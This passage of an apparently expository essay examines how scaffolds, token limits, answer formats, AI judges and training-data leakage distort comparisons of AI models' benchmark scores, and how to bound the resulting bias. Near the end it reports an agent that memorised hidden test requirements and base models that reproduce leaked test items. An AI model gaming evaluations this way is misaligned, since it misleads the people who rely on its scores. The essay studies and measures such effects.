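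Other restrictions, such as allowing only one submission per run, can make newer models' lead look larger. Allowing repeated submissions raised the share of successful runs by between 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, newer models tended to gain less from this because they solved more tasks at the first attempt. These trends are tentative because they are based on only six models.

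Evaluators can also split the same token budget among ten shorter runs and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it raised the average by only 2.8 points, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse than with one long run.

Feedback and repeated submissions both somewhat inflate these scores. A user without an answer key cannot always tell which of a model's answers is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

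Readers of published results usually cannot check whether two models had the same budget. McFadyen and colleagues searched 61 sources, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, for the limits used on the five benchmarks. They found no stated token limit in 42 sources, no stated time limit in 47 and no stated turn limit in 57.

### Scaffolds in safety tests

David Gringras ran the largest of these experiments for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, with 60,112 scored runs. Six models answered questions directly and in three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold gave the model a few simple tools, the multi-agent scaffold had a second copy of the model criticize the first answer, and the map-reduce scaffold split the question into parts, had the model answer each separately, and combined the answers. The four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, appropriate refusals, and sycophancy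 (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Each score is the percentage of answers counted as safe.

A scaffold can have almost no effect on the average score and still reverse the order of two models. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes of less than 2 points as negligible, and both passed that test. But the multi-agent scaffold lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. GPT-5.2 was 6.4 points ahead of Llama 4 when both answered directly and 1.3 points behind when both used the scaffold.

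Map-reduce lowered the average score by 7.3 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Its effect on the 500 sycophancy questions was only +0.4 points on average, but this conceals two large changes in opposite directions. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model resisted agreeing with the user. (Gemini is missing because a different version of the model had answered these questions.)

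| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Change from direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

Opus led Llama 4 by 34.6 to 38.0 points in the first three conditions but by only 2.4 points in map-reduce. The drop of 35.6 points from the direct condition to map-reduce has a margin of error of at most about 8 points, even if we ignore the fact that the models answered the same questions.

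This pair is also an exception to the usual advice to keep test conditions the same. Averaged across the direct and map-reduce conditions, Opus leads Llama 4 by 20.2 points. Testing both models in the direct condition overstates that lead by 17.8 points. Testing Opus in map-reduce and Llama 4 in the direct condition gives a lead of 21.2 points, only 1 point too high, because the two models' shifts nearly cancel. An evaluator would need to know both shifts to rely on this.

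Part of the map-reduce effect comes from missing answer options. The benchmarks for bias, misconceptions and sycophancy are multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the separate parts of a question almost never included the options. When Gringras reran 200 of the bias and misconception questions with the options restored, four models regained between 40% and 91% of the loss and Llama 4 regained none. Opus's lead over DeepSeek on these questions was 13.5 points when both answered directly, 28.0 in map-reduce, and 22.5 in map-reduce with the options restored. Two teams that describe their scaffold as "map-reduce" could therefore measure quite different leads.

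The wording of instructions can matter as much as the structure of a scaffold. In another test, six models used a chain of four calls to answer 300 questions about social bias, and only the instructions for reviewing the answer changed. Opus led Mistral Large 2 by 5.7 points with minimal instructions and by 27.3 points with instructions that pressed the models hard to look for bias. The stronger wording made several models answer that they could not tell, even when the passage contained the answer. Gringras reports only descriptive results for this test, without the significance tests he had planned.

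One weakness of the whole study is that Gringras mainly used Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, to build the software that ran the study. Without Opus, the average map-reduce effect shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were higher by 4.8 points for social bias, 5.7 for misconceptions and 19.6 for sycophancy, but lower by 9.2 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test included for comparison. Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers with a fixed rule and the open-ended ones with a language model, so these differences include any scoring errors by the language model as well as the effect of the format.

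Every model lost between 7.0 and 11.0 points on MMLU, so the gap between any two models changed by at most 4 points. On the bias questions, the gains ranged from 3.3 to 9.2 points.

The sycophancy questions were very different:

| Model | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 |
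| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 |

On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 was 15 points ahead of Opus in the multiple-choice version and 15 points behind in the open-ended one. With only 70 questions, this 30-point change has a margin of error of about 22 points, according to a cautious calculation that ignores the pairing of questions. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the change, but its size is uncertain. The multiple-choice scores differ from those in the previous table because they come from a smaller set of questions and include runs in which the model answered several times and combined the results.

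### The measured effects together

All sizes in the table are in points. The average shift would bias a comparison only if the models ran under different conditions, but the changes in leads occurred with both models running under the same conditions. The largest change is the most extreme among ten or fifteen pairs of models, so it is a better guide to what is possible than to what to expect. A dash marks a value that can't be calculated from the published results.

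| Condition changed | Setting | Average shift | Typical change in a lead | Largest change in a lead | Did the effect vary by model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing resources, strict limit to none | Anthropic: Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +6 (one model) | – | – | Yes, in size |
| Memory, raised to five times the baseline | Anthropic: SWE-bench | +1.5 | – | – | Not reported |
| Scaffold and tools | Starace: GAIA, harder questions | +15.3 | 15.8 | 26.4 | Yes |
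| Scaffold, same tools | Starace: GAIA, harder questions | −3.2 | 19.8 | 37.0 | Yes, even in direction |
| Scaffold | Zhang and colleagues: τ-bench, 15 tasks | Up to 26.7 in one model | – | At least 6.7 | Too few tasks to tell |
| Token limit | McFadyen and colleagues: Humanity's Last Exam | +8.3 | 10.6 | – | Yes |
| Token limit | McFadyen and colleagues: FrontierMath, 12 problems | +11.4 | 18.1 | – | Yes |
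| Token limit | McFadyen and colleagues: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench Hard | +0.1 to +1.3 | 0.2 to 1.9 | – | Little |
| Direct answer to multi-agent scaffold | Gringras: four safety benchmarks | −0.8 | 4.1 | 7.7 | Yes, even in direction |
| Direct answer to map-reduce scaffold | Gringras: sycophancy | +0.4 | 18.2 | 35.6 | Yes, even in direction |
| Review instructions, minimal to strong | Gringras: social bias | −9.1 | 10.8 | 21.6 | Yes |
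| Multiple-choice to open-ended | Gringras: sycophancy | +19.6 | 17.8 | 30.0 | Yes |
| Multiple-choice to open-ended | Gringras: social bias | +4.8 | 3.5 | 5.9 | Somewhat |
| Multiple-choice to open-ended | Gringras: MMLU | −9.2 | – | 4.0 | Little |

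## Choosing the bound and defending it

The running example has used a bound of 3 points without justification. The evaluators have to base the bound on evidence about the scaffolds, because they cannot derive it from the comparison between A and B.

### Why the comparison cannot supply its own bound

The 1,000 results in the running example fit two explanations equally well: either A is truly 5 points better and the scaffolds make no difference, or A is truly 2 points better and its scaffold, S, adds 3 points.

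A valid 95% interval must therefore be long, even when there is no bias. Suppose the bias can be as large as 3 points in either direction. If A is 2 points better and S adds 3, the results look the same as if A were 5 points better and the scaffolds made no difference. The interval must contain 2 at least 95% of the time in the first case, so it must do so in the second case too. By the same reasoning, it must contain 8 at least 95% of the time, because A could be 8 points better and S could lower its score by 3. So the interval contains both 2 and 8 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, it is at least 6 points long.

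Swapping the scaffolds on 50 of the 500 tasks, as in the previous example, makes the two worlds slightly different. On the swapped tasks, A's expected lead is 5 points if the scaffolds make no difference and −1 if S adds 3 points. But a lead on 50 tasks has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the best test with a 5% false alarm rate would distinguish the two worlds only about 35% of the time. An interval with 95% coverage must therefore still contain a lead of 2 points at least 65% of the time when there is no bias.

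Armstrong and Kolesár use the same idea in their general proof. They look for the two possible truths that are hardest to tell apart for a given difference in the quantity of interest. In a regression discontinuity design, these are two curves that differ at the cutoff and then converge as fast as the limit on their slope allows. They also find that, for the height of a curve at one point in large samples, even an interval designed to be as short as possible for flat curves is only about 4% shorter, on average, than one designed for the steepest curves allowed.

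Evaluators therefore can't start with a very cautious bound and rely on the data to shrink the interval. With a bound of 10 points, the interval in the running example extends 12.5 points to each side. According to a formula from Armstrong and colleagues, any other interval that is valid for the same bound must extend at least 12.0 points to each side on average, even if the bias is zero. If the evaluators can defend a bound of 3 points instead, the interval extends 5.5 points to each side. The problem also isn't limited to a few cases. *Confidence Intervals for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2015) shows that, in regressions where only some of many controls matter, a valid interval must be long for a large set of possible parameter values.

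Evaluators can get around the result with different assumptions or a weaker guarantee. If they know that the scaffolds could only have favoured B, they can conclude that A is better without a numerical bound on the bias. The one-sided lower limit on A's lead is 5.0 − 1.645 × 1.5 = 2.5 points, and any bias would mean that A's true lead is larger than the measured one. Another option Armstrong and Kolesár mention is to require 95% coverage only on average over many quantities. That might suit someone studying a whole leaderboard, but not someone choosing between two models.

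### When the data show that a bound is too low

The data can contradict a bound. In the swapped example, A led by 5.3 points on the ordinary tasks and by 2.0 on the swapped ones. Half the difference between those leads, 1.7 points, estimates the scaffold's effect, with a standard error of 2.5. The lower confidence limit, 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, is negative, so these results are compatible with any bound. If A had been 12 points behind on the swapped tasks, the estimated effect would have been 8.7 points and the lower limit about 3.8, so the evaluators would have had to abandon a bound of 3.

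For several nuisance conditions at once, Armstrong and colleagues give a lower limit on C, the bound on the overall size of the effects:

lower limit = largest value of (λ − λ\*)/(λ + λ\*) × Pen(γ̂(λ)) over all λ greater than λ\*

Here γ̂(λ) is the set of nuisance effects estimated by regressing the scores with a penalty of strength λ on large effects. The threshold λ\* is high enough that random error alone would cross it in only 5% of data sets. The calculation shrinks the estimated effects enough that the result is no larger than their true size in at least 95% of data sets.

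This formula can handle many conditions, but its limits are more cautious than those from simple subtraction. For the single 8.7-point scaffold effect described above, it gives a lower limit of only 0.3 points, compared with 3.8 from subtraction. Subtraction is therefore the better choice when only one condition is in doubt.

Neither calculation can confirm that a bound is high enough. If model A always ran in scaffold S and model B always ran in scaffold T, the lower limit is zero however large the scaffolds' effect was, because the models alone could explain the whole difference.

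### Rerunning some of the tasks

A side experiment gives the most direct evidence about a bias. Suppose the evaluators want the difference between the models in scaffold T. They choose 100 of the 500 tasks at random and run A on them in T, with several attempts at each. On these tasks, A's lead over B is 1 point smaller than when A ran in S. This shift estimates the bias, with a standard error of 2 points.

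Setting B to 1 would give an interval of 1.5 to 8.5, which suggests that A is better. But the true bias could easily be 4 points, so the bound has to allow for the error in the side experiment. One way is to divide the 5% error rate between two steps. The evaluators first calculate an upper limit on the size of the bias that is wrong at most 2.5% of the time:

B = 1 + 1.96 × 2 = 4.9 points

The evaluators then use this B in an interval with a 2.5% error rate instead of 5%. The half-width is 4.9 + 1.96 × 1.5 = 7.9 points. The final interval can miss the true difference only if the bound is too low or the interval misses despite a correct bound, so the total error rate is at most 5%. This is a Bonferroni correction, and it works even though the two steps share tasks. They can divide the 5% differently, but must choose the split before seeing the results.

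| Error rate for the bound | Error rate for the interval | B | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 5.7 | 8.3 | −3.3 to 13.3 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.9 | 7.9 | −2.9 to 12.9 |
| 4% | 1% | 4.5 | 8.0 | −3.0 to 13.0 |

All three intervals are longer than the one with the original bound of 3 points, which ran from −0.5 to 10.5. The two-step method wastes information here because it uses only the size of the measured shift, not its direction. Subtracting the shift from the original difference is better, and gives 4.0 points. If the errors in the two numbers are independent, the standard error is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, and the ordinary 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 8.9. This interval doesn't require a bound, because the side experiment measured the bias itself. Rerunning about 75 tasks would have been enough to make this interval shorter than the one based on a 3-point bound.

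If the evaluators had already justified the 3-point bound with other evidence, they could use both. The best-weights method for mixed test conditions would then subtract about two-thirds of the shift and give an interval of −0.04 to 8.7.

The two-step method is more useful when the side experiment measures something related to the bias but not the bias itself. For example, the evaluators may no longer have access to A and have to rerun a similar model. They might assume that the scaffold affects A no more than it affects the similar model, but not that it affects both in the same direction. In that case they cannot subtract the shift, and the 4.9-point bound is appropriate.

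A side experiment is the strongest basis for a bound because it can use the same tasks and models as the comparison. However, it is expensive, and evaluators cannot rerun a model in a scaffold that its developer keeps private. They also learn nothing about conditions they did not think to change.

### Adapting the estimate to an unknown bias

After the side experiment, the evaluators have two estimates of A's lead. The original estimate of 5.0 points may be biased, while the corrected estimate of 4.0 points is unbiased but noisier than the original. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, show how to combine two such estimates without a bound on the bias.

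They compare each method with an imaginary analyst, called an oracle, who knows how large the bias could be and chooses the best estimate for that size. No real method can match the oracle for every possible bias. The adaptive estimate is the one whose mean squared error, as a multiple of the oracle's, is lowest in the worst case. A simple rule called soft thresholding comes close to it. The rule ignores the measured shift if it is below a threshold, and otherwise subtracts only the part above the threshold. In standard errors of the shift, the threshold is about

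0.45 − 0.24 × ln(variance of the precise estimate / variance of the unbiased estimate)

In the example, the variance ratio is 1.5²/2.5² = 0.36, so the threshold is 0.7 standard errors, or 1.4 points. The measured shift of 1 point is smaller than that, so the estimate stays at 5.0. If the shift had been 4 points, the rule would have subtracted 2.6 and given an estimate of 2.4.

Armstrong, Kline and Sun apply their method to a study of how newspapers affected turnout in US presidential elections. A precise but possibly biased estimate is that each additional newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points (standard error 0.09). A more robust estimate is 0.43 (standard error 0.14). Soft thresholding gives 0.36, and its mean squared error is at most 46% above the oracle's.

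A more common approach is to test whether the two estimates differ significantly and keep the more precise one if they do not. In the newspaper example, the mean squared error of this approach can be more than twice the oracle's. Evaluators do the same thing when they run a small side experiment, find no significant effect and ignore the scaffolds. In the running example, they would report the ordinary interval of 2.1 to 7.9. The coverage of such intervals could fall as low as 67% in the newspaper example, where the ratio of the two standard errors was nearly the same as here.

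The adaptive estimate does not give a shorter valid interval. In the newspaper example, an interval centred on the soft-thresholding estimate has to extend 2.11 standard errors of the unbiased estimate to each side to keep 95% coverage for biases of nearly any size, compared with 1.96 for an interval centred on the unbiased estimate. If researchers use 1.96 around the soft-thresholding estimate, coverage ranges from 93% to 98%, depending on the bias. Armstrong, Kline and Sun think some researchers may find this compromise acceptable, but it no longer guarantees 95% coverage.

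Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, found the same contrast when combining a small, unbiased randomized trial with a large set of patient records that may be biased. Without any prior knowledge of the bias, an estimate can gain nearly all the available precision from the records, but a confidence interval generally cannot. Unless researchers already have good reason to think the bias is very small, adding the records can shorten the trial's interval by at most a constant factor, no matter how many records there are. Evaluators can therefore report an adaptive estimate as their best guess, but they should take the interval from the corrected difference or from a bound they can defend.

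### Borrowing a bound from other measurements

If the evaluators can't run a side experiment, they can set the bound to the largest effect anyone has measured on similar benchmarks. If the models ran in different scaffolds, the relevant effect is how much changing the scaffold shifts one model's score. If they shared a scaffold, the relevant effect is how much changing that scaffold shifts one model's lead over the other.

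Published measurements are free to use, and the evaluators could not have influenced them, because other people made them for other purposes. But the resulting bound depends heavily on which benchmarks count as similar. Raising the token limit typically changed one model's lead over another by 10.6 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 0.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. The largest published effect can also be too large to give a useful bound. For example, Starace measured a lead that changed by 37 points between two scaffolds with the same tools.

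A bound set at the largest past effect may still be too small for the next comparison. Suppose the evaluators have k earlier effects and no reason to expect the new one to be larger or smaller. The new effect is then equally likely to have any rank among the k + 1, so it exceeds all the earlier ones with probability 1/(k + 1). With 10 earlier effects, the bound fails about 9% of the time. Reducing this to the 2.5% used in the two-step method requires 39 earlier effects. The effects also need to come from separate experiments, because ten pairs formed from the same five models are much less informative than ten unrelated pairs.

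Economists often set a bound by comparing an unmeasured influence with a measured one. Armstrong and colleagues cite Oster (2019) and Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) as examples, and use the same approach to set the bound C to ρ (rho) times an observed effect. Their default is ρ = 1, the value they use in their simulations.

In an evaluation, the bound can be based on the measured effect of another nuisance condition. Suppose doubling the time limit moves A's score by 2 points, and the evaluators assume that the scaffold matters at most ρ times as much. With ρ = 1, the bound is 2 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 9.5. The conclusion that A is better holds up to a ρ of about 1.3. Readers may find it easier to judge whether a scaffold matters 1.3 times as much as a time limit than to judge a bound in points. If the 2-point estimate is uncertain, the evaluators should again divide the error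 rate between two steps. Armstrong and colleagues say that this is formally necessary, although coverage in their simulations was good without it when the assumption about ρ was true.

The weakness of this approach is that a scaffold may have little in common with a time limit. Evaluators tend to measure the conditions that are easiest to change, and those may matter least. Some rules of thumb from economics may also fail for AI models. In the lottery study, Armstrong and colleagues allowed the interactions about a fifth of the explanatory power of the main effects, because interactions usually explain less. In Starace's data, by contrast, switching between two scaffolds with the same tools changed the models' leads over each other far more than it changed their average score.

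The bound can also be set relative to past deviations. Rambachan and Roth (2023) do this for studies that compare two groups before and after a policy change. The groups might have drifted apart even without the policy, so they assume that any such drift after the change is at most a chosen multiple of the largest drift before it.

Evaluators could do the same with repeated measurements of an unchanged model. The typical difference of 5.4 points between resubmissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard is one example. The main advantage of this approach is that such differences reflect every condition that changed between the runs, including ones nobody recorded. The differences also include random error, which makes the bound larger than necessary. The approach fails if the new comparison involves a kind of change that never happened before, such as a scaffold that gives the agent a new tool.

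### Is any bound arbitrary?

Evaluators choose a bound even when they report the ordinary interval, which is the special case in which B is zero, as Armstrong and Kolesár point out. In the running example, that choice assumes that two different scaffolds are worth exactly the same number of points, which is harder to defend than a bound of 3. Critics may object that evaluators can get almost any interval they like by choosing a suitable bound, but reporting the ordinary interval does not remove that choice.

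Huang and McCartan (2026) argue in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* that choosing one method over another implies a belief about how badly the other method's assumptions fail. They reanalyse a study of how surveillance affected protest in Communist Poland, where two methods were available. One compares towns directly and assumes that every relevant difference between them was measured. The other uses the number of local priests who secretly worked with the police as a source of nearly random variation in surveillance. Similarly, suppose an evaluation team finds a 5-point lead with separate scaffolds and a 1-point lead with a shared one. If both measurements are precise and the team reports only the 5 points as the difference between the models, that choice implies a belief about the bias in the shared-scaffold result.

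Readers who disagree with the bound can compare their own with the breakdown value, which is 2.5 points in the running example. The breakdown value depends on the evaluators' choice of estimand and data, but not on their choice of B.

A more serious problem is that evaluators can choose the bound after seeing the result. Suppose A and B are equally good and the scaffolds favour A by 3 points. Evaluators who commit to a bound of 3 points in advance will wrongly declare A better 5% of the time. If they instead consider any bound from 1 to 3 points reasonable and pick whichever makes A's lead significant, they will wrongly declare A better 37% of the time, and their reports won't show that they chose the bound this way.

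The remedy is to register the bound by depositing a dated statement of it before anyone sees the scores. A plan like the one Starace registered for the GAIA experiment could easily include a bias bound. In the running example, the evaluators might state that the estimand is the difference between the models in scaffold T, that S moved the scores of three earlier models by at most 2 points on similar tasks, and that the bound is 1.5 times that, or 3 points. They should also give the confidence level and explain how they will combine the bounds if several conditions differ. If the bound will come from a side experiment, they can register the formula instead of a number.

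Evaluators cannot register the bound in advance when the scores are already public, as on a leaderboard. They can instead ask someone who knows the scaffolds but has not seen the scores to set the bound, or they can report the breakdown value without claiming that any particular bound is right.

After registering a bound, the evaluators may learn that it was too low, for example from the lower confidence limit. They can then safely raise it, because a larger bound only widens the interval, which cannot reduce its coverage. Lowering the bound after seeing the scores can reduce coverage, so if new evidence supports a smaller bound, the evaluators should report the narrower interval separately and keep the one based on the registered bound as the main result.

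## Biases for which a useful bound is hard to defend

Scores lie between 0% and 100%, so every bias has some bound. If evaluators knew nothing about how the test conditions had distorted two scores, model A's true lead over model B could be anything from −100 to 100 points. That range is correct but too wide to be useful. In the running example, A's measured lead of 5 points stops being significant once the bound exceeds 2.5 points.

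A bound small enough to be useful is hard to defend when an AI model grades the answers, or when the models being compared may have seen the test questions in training or may behave differently because they recognize a test. In each case, the evaluators have to decide whether to widen the interval, correct the estimate or decline to report a difference.

### Errors by an AI judge

A simple program cannot check the answers in many evals, so evaluators use a judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A model's judged score is therefore

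judged score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the true score gives the bias:

bias = (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity) − true score × (1 − sensitivity)

The bias in a model's score is the share of its answers that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are right but rejected. The bias in a comparison is model A's bias minus model B's.

Suppose models A and B both answer 70% of the questions correctly. The judge marks 95% of each model's correct answers as correct, but it also marks 10% of A's wrong answers and 20% of B's as correct, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more convincing. A's judged score is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5%, and B's is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%. B appears to be 3 points better, although the models are equally good. A check of the judge's overall accuracy would probably not reveal the problem,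 because the judge grades 93.5% of A's answers and 90.5% of B's correctly.

If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, it would shrink the difference between them without reversing it. The measured difference would be the true difference times J, where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. With B's rates, J is 0.75, so a true lead of 8 points would appear as 6 points.

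The judge's verdicts alone cannot supply a bound. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that any pattern of verdicts is compatible with any true score from 0% to 100%, because the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. Adding more judges or wordings does not help, since the same mistakes may occur with all of them. The range stays just as wide even if we assume that the judge accepts right answers at least as often as wrong ones.

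The range narrows only when evaluators can defend a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity. The true score is then at least

(judged score + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity

and at most

judged score / minimum sensitivity

If sensitivity is at least 0.90 and specificity is at least 0.80, A's true score in the example is between 61.9% and 77.2%, and B's is between 65.6% and 80.6%. A's lead could be anything from −18.7 to 11.6 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error.

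Evaluators can get a smaller bound by limiting how much the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose two models both have true scores of 70%. If the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers differs between them by at most 10 percentage points, and its rate of rejecting right answers differs by at most 5, then the bias is at most 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 points.

But such limits may not hold even across school subjects. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer, and the answer key showed whether their verdicts were right. In math, law and engineering, each judge's sensitivity differed between the two models by at most about 8 percentage points. In biology, the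 differences were 23 and 24 points. A bound based on the other three subjects would have been much too small for biology.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Human grades for a sample of answers let evaluators correct the estimate instead of bounding the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

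corrected score = (judged score + specificity − 1) / J

In the example, this gives (0.695 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85 = 70% for A and (0.725 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75 = 70% for B. In practice, the evaluators estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the human-graded sample, and Lee and colleagues' interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates.

To save money, evaluators might have humans grade only one model's answers and use the resulting rates for both. The correction then divides the measured difference by J. In the example, B's apparent lead of 3 points grows to 3.5 with A's rates or 4.0 with B's, although the true difference is zero. Dividing by J restores a real lead that the judge has shrunk, but it also enlarges any error that comes from the judge treating the models differently. With a weak judge whose J is 0.2, a 3-point error becomes 15 points.

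Fiedler found this on real data. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. The shared correction used human labels for Qwen's answers only. The last column uses human labels for both models and applies PPI++, a method that starts from those labels and adjusts them using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers.

| Subject and judge | J for Gemma / Qwen | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | PPI++, labels for both models |
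|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.4 (−4.4 to 3.7) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 / 0.53 | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

In biology, the difference in raw verdicts already had the wrong sign. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but less than 3% of Qwen's. The shared correction then divided this error by Qwen's J of 0.38 or 0.53, which roughly tripled or doubled it. All the intervals for the raw and shared estimates in the table exclude zero on the wrong side, except in math, where the models were practically tied and the intervals show a lead for Qwen that did not exist.

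The math results also show that a significance test on J is not enough to justify sharing labels. Neither judge's J differed significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead.

Labels for both models corrected the comparison in math. In biology they restored the right sign, but the estimates were about 9 points too high. Fiedler computed four PPI++ intervals for biology, using two judges and two amounts of labelling, and three of them missed the true lead. All four used the same split between labelled and unlabelled questions, so a single unlucky split could explain every miss. When a judge is nearly useless, PPI++ gives its verdicts little weight and relies almost entirely on the human grades. This avoids the amplification, but the estimate is then only as good as the labelled sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula with separate labels did worse, giving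 intervals roughly 100 points wide.

Even with a good judge, the correction needs many human grades. Suppose humans in the earlier example grade 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each model. If the errors in the two corrections are independent, uncertainty about the judge alone gives the corrected difference a standard error of 3.3 points, however many other answers the judge grades. Without a judge, human grades for both models on the same 200 tasks would give a standard error of about 2.4 points, if the task-by-task differences varied as much as in the running example. Evaluators should therefore check that a judge adds precision before using it to compare models.

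When J is reasonably high for both models, evaluators should correct the estimate with labels for both. A bias bound can then cover smaller remaining doubts, for example if the labelled answers came from a slightly earlier version of a model. If J is close to zero for either model, evaluators should use only the human grades to estimate the difference.

### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen a test question and its answer in training may solve it from memory. If this can affect at most 10% of the tasks, the model's average score can be off by at most 10 points, because each affected result can only change from failure to success or the reverse. Horowitz and Manski (1995) developed bounds of this kind for data in which a limited share of the records is corrupted.

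A model normally scores higher if it has already seen some of the tasks. If either model in the running example may have seen up to 10% of them, the bias is between −10 and 10 points, and the interval for A's lead runs from −7.5 to 17.5. If only A could have seen them, the bias is between 0 and 10 points in A's favour, and the recentred interval runs from −7.5 to 7.5. A's lead remains significant only if A has seen at most 12 of the 500 tasks.

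Evaluators who know which tasks leaked can drop them for both models and compare results on the rest, so they do not need this bound. Removing 50 of 500 tasks raises the standard error only from 1.5 to about 1.6 points. The remaining tasks must still represent the kind of task the claim is about.

Usually nobody outside the company that built a model knows what share of the test items appeared in its training data. According to *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), most developers publish no figures on this overlap, and outsiders cannot measure it without access to the training data. Outside tests can show that a model has seen some items, but they cannot rule out that it has seen others. In 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem text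 for some tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage in four base models, meaning models not yet trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the item's whole question and reference answer, neither of which was even partly in the prompt. The table shows the share of leaked items on three benchmarks, then the average score on all 20 benchmarks in the study.

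| Base model | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K (school math) | OpenBookQA (science) | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

Marking the leaked items wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. This is a worst case, because ERNIE would presumably have solved some of those items anyway. On HumanEval, the adjustment lowers its score from 100% to 3.7%, which is almost no help in judging how well it can program. Applying the worst case to one model at a time puts ERNIE's lead over DeepSeek between −9.4 and 8.7 points, so these results do not establish which model is better. Even this range may be too narrow, because a model can have learned from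 an item that it does not reproduce word for word.

Agents can also memorize the hidden tests that check their work. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, its list included the four exact ranges that the hidden test checks. An AI judge found such hidden requirements in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the models solved tasks normally, the counts were 9 and 1 out of 63 tasks, respectively. Treating all 34 tasks as affected would give a bound of 52 points.

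### When both models have seen the test

Leakage biases a comparison only to the extent that it helps one model more than the other. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared 47 older models' scores on the original questions from four benchmarks with their scores on paraphrases. A model that has memorized the original wording should lose more points on the paraphrases than a clean model. This extra loss had a median of zero and was at most 3.5 points in 95% of cases. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

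Xiao and Cheng also tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. Those models had an average extra loss of 18.7 points, while models trained only on the official training questions had none. The method did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, but newly written questions did.

Rankings from the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This is reassuring for a leaderboard of models with widely varying ability, but much less so for two close competitors, since an advantage of 3.5 points would make A's lead in the running example inconclusive. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also found that gains related to contamination were widespread but varied between models.

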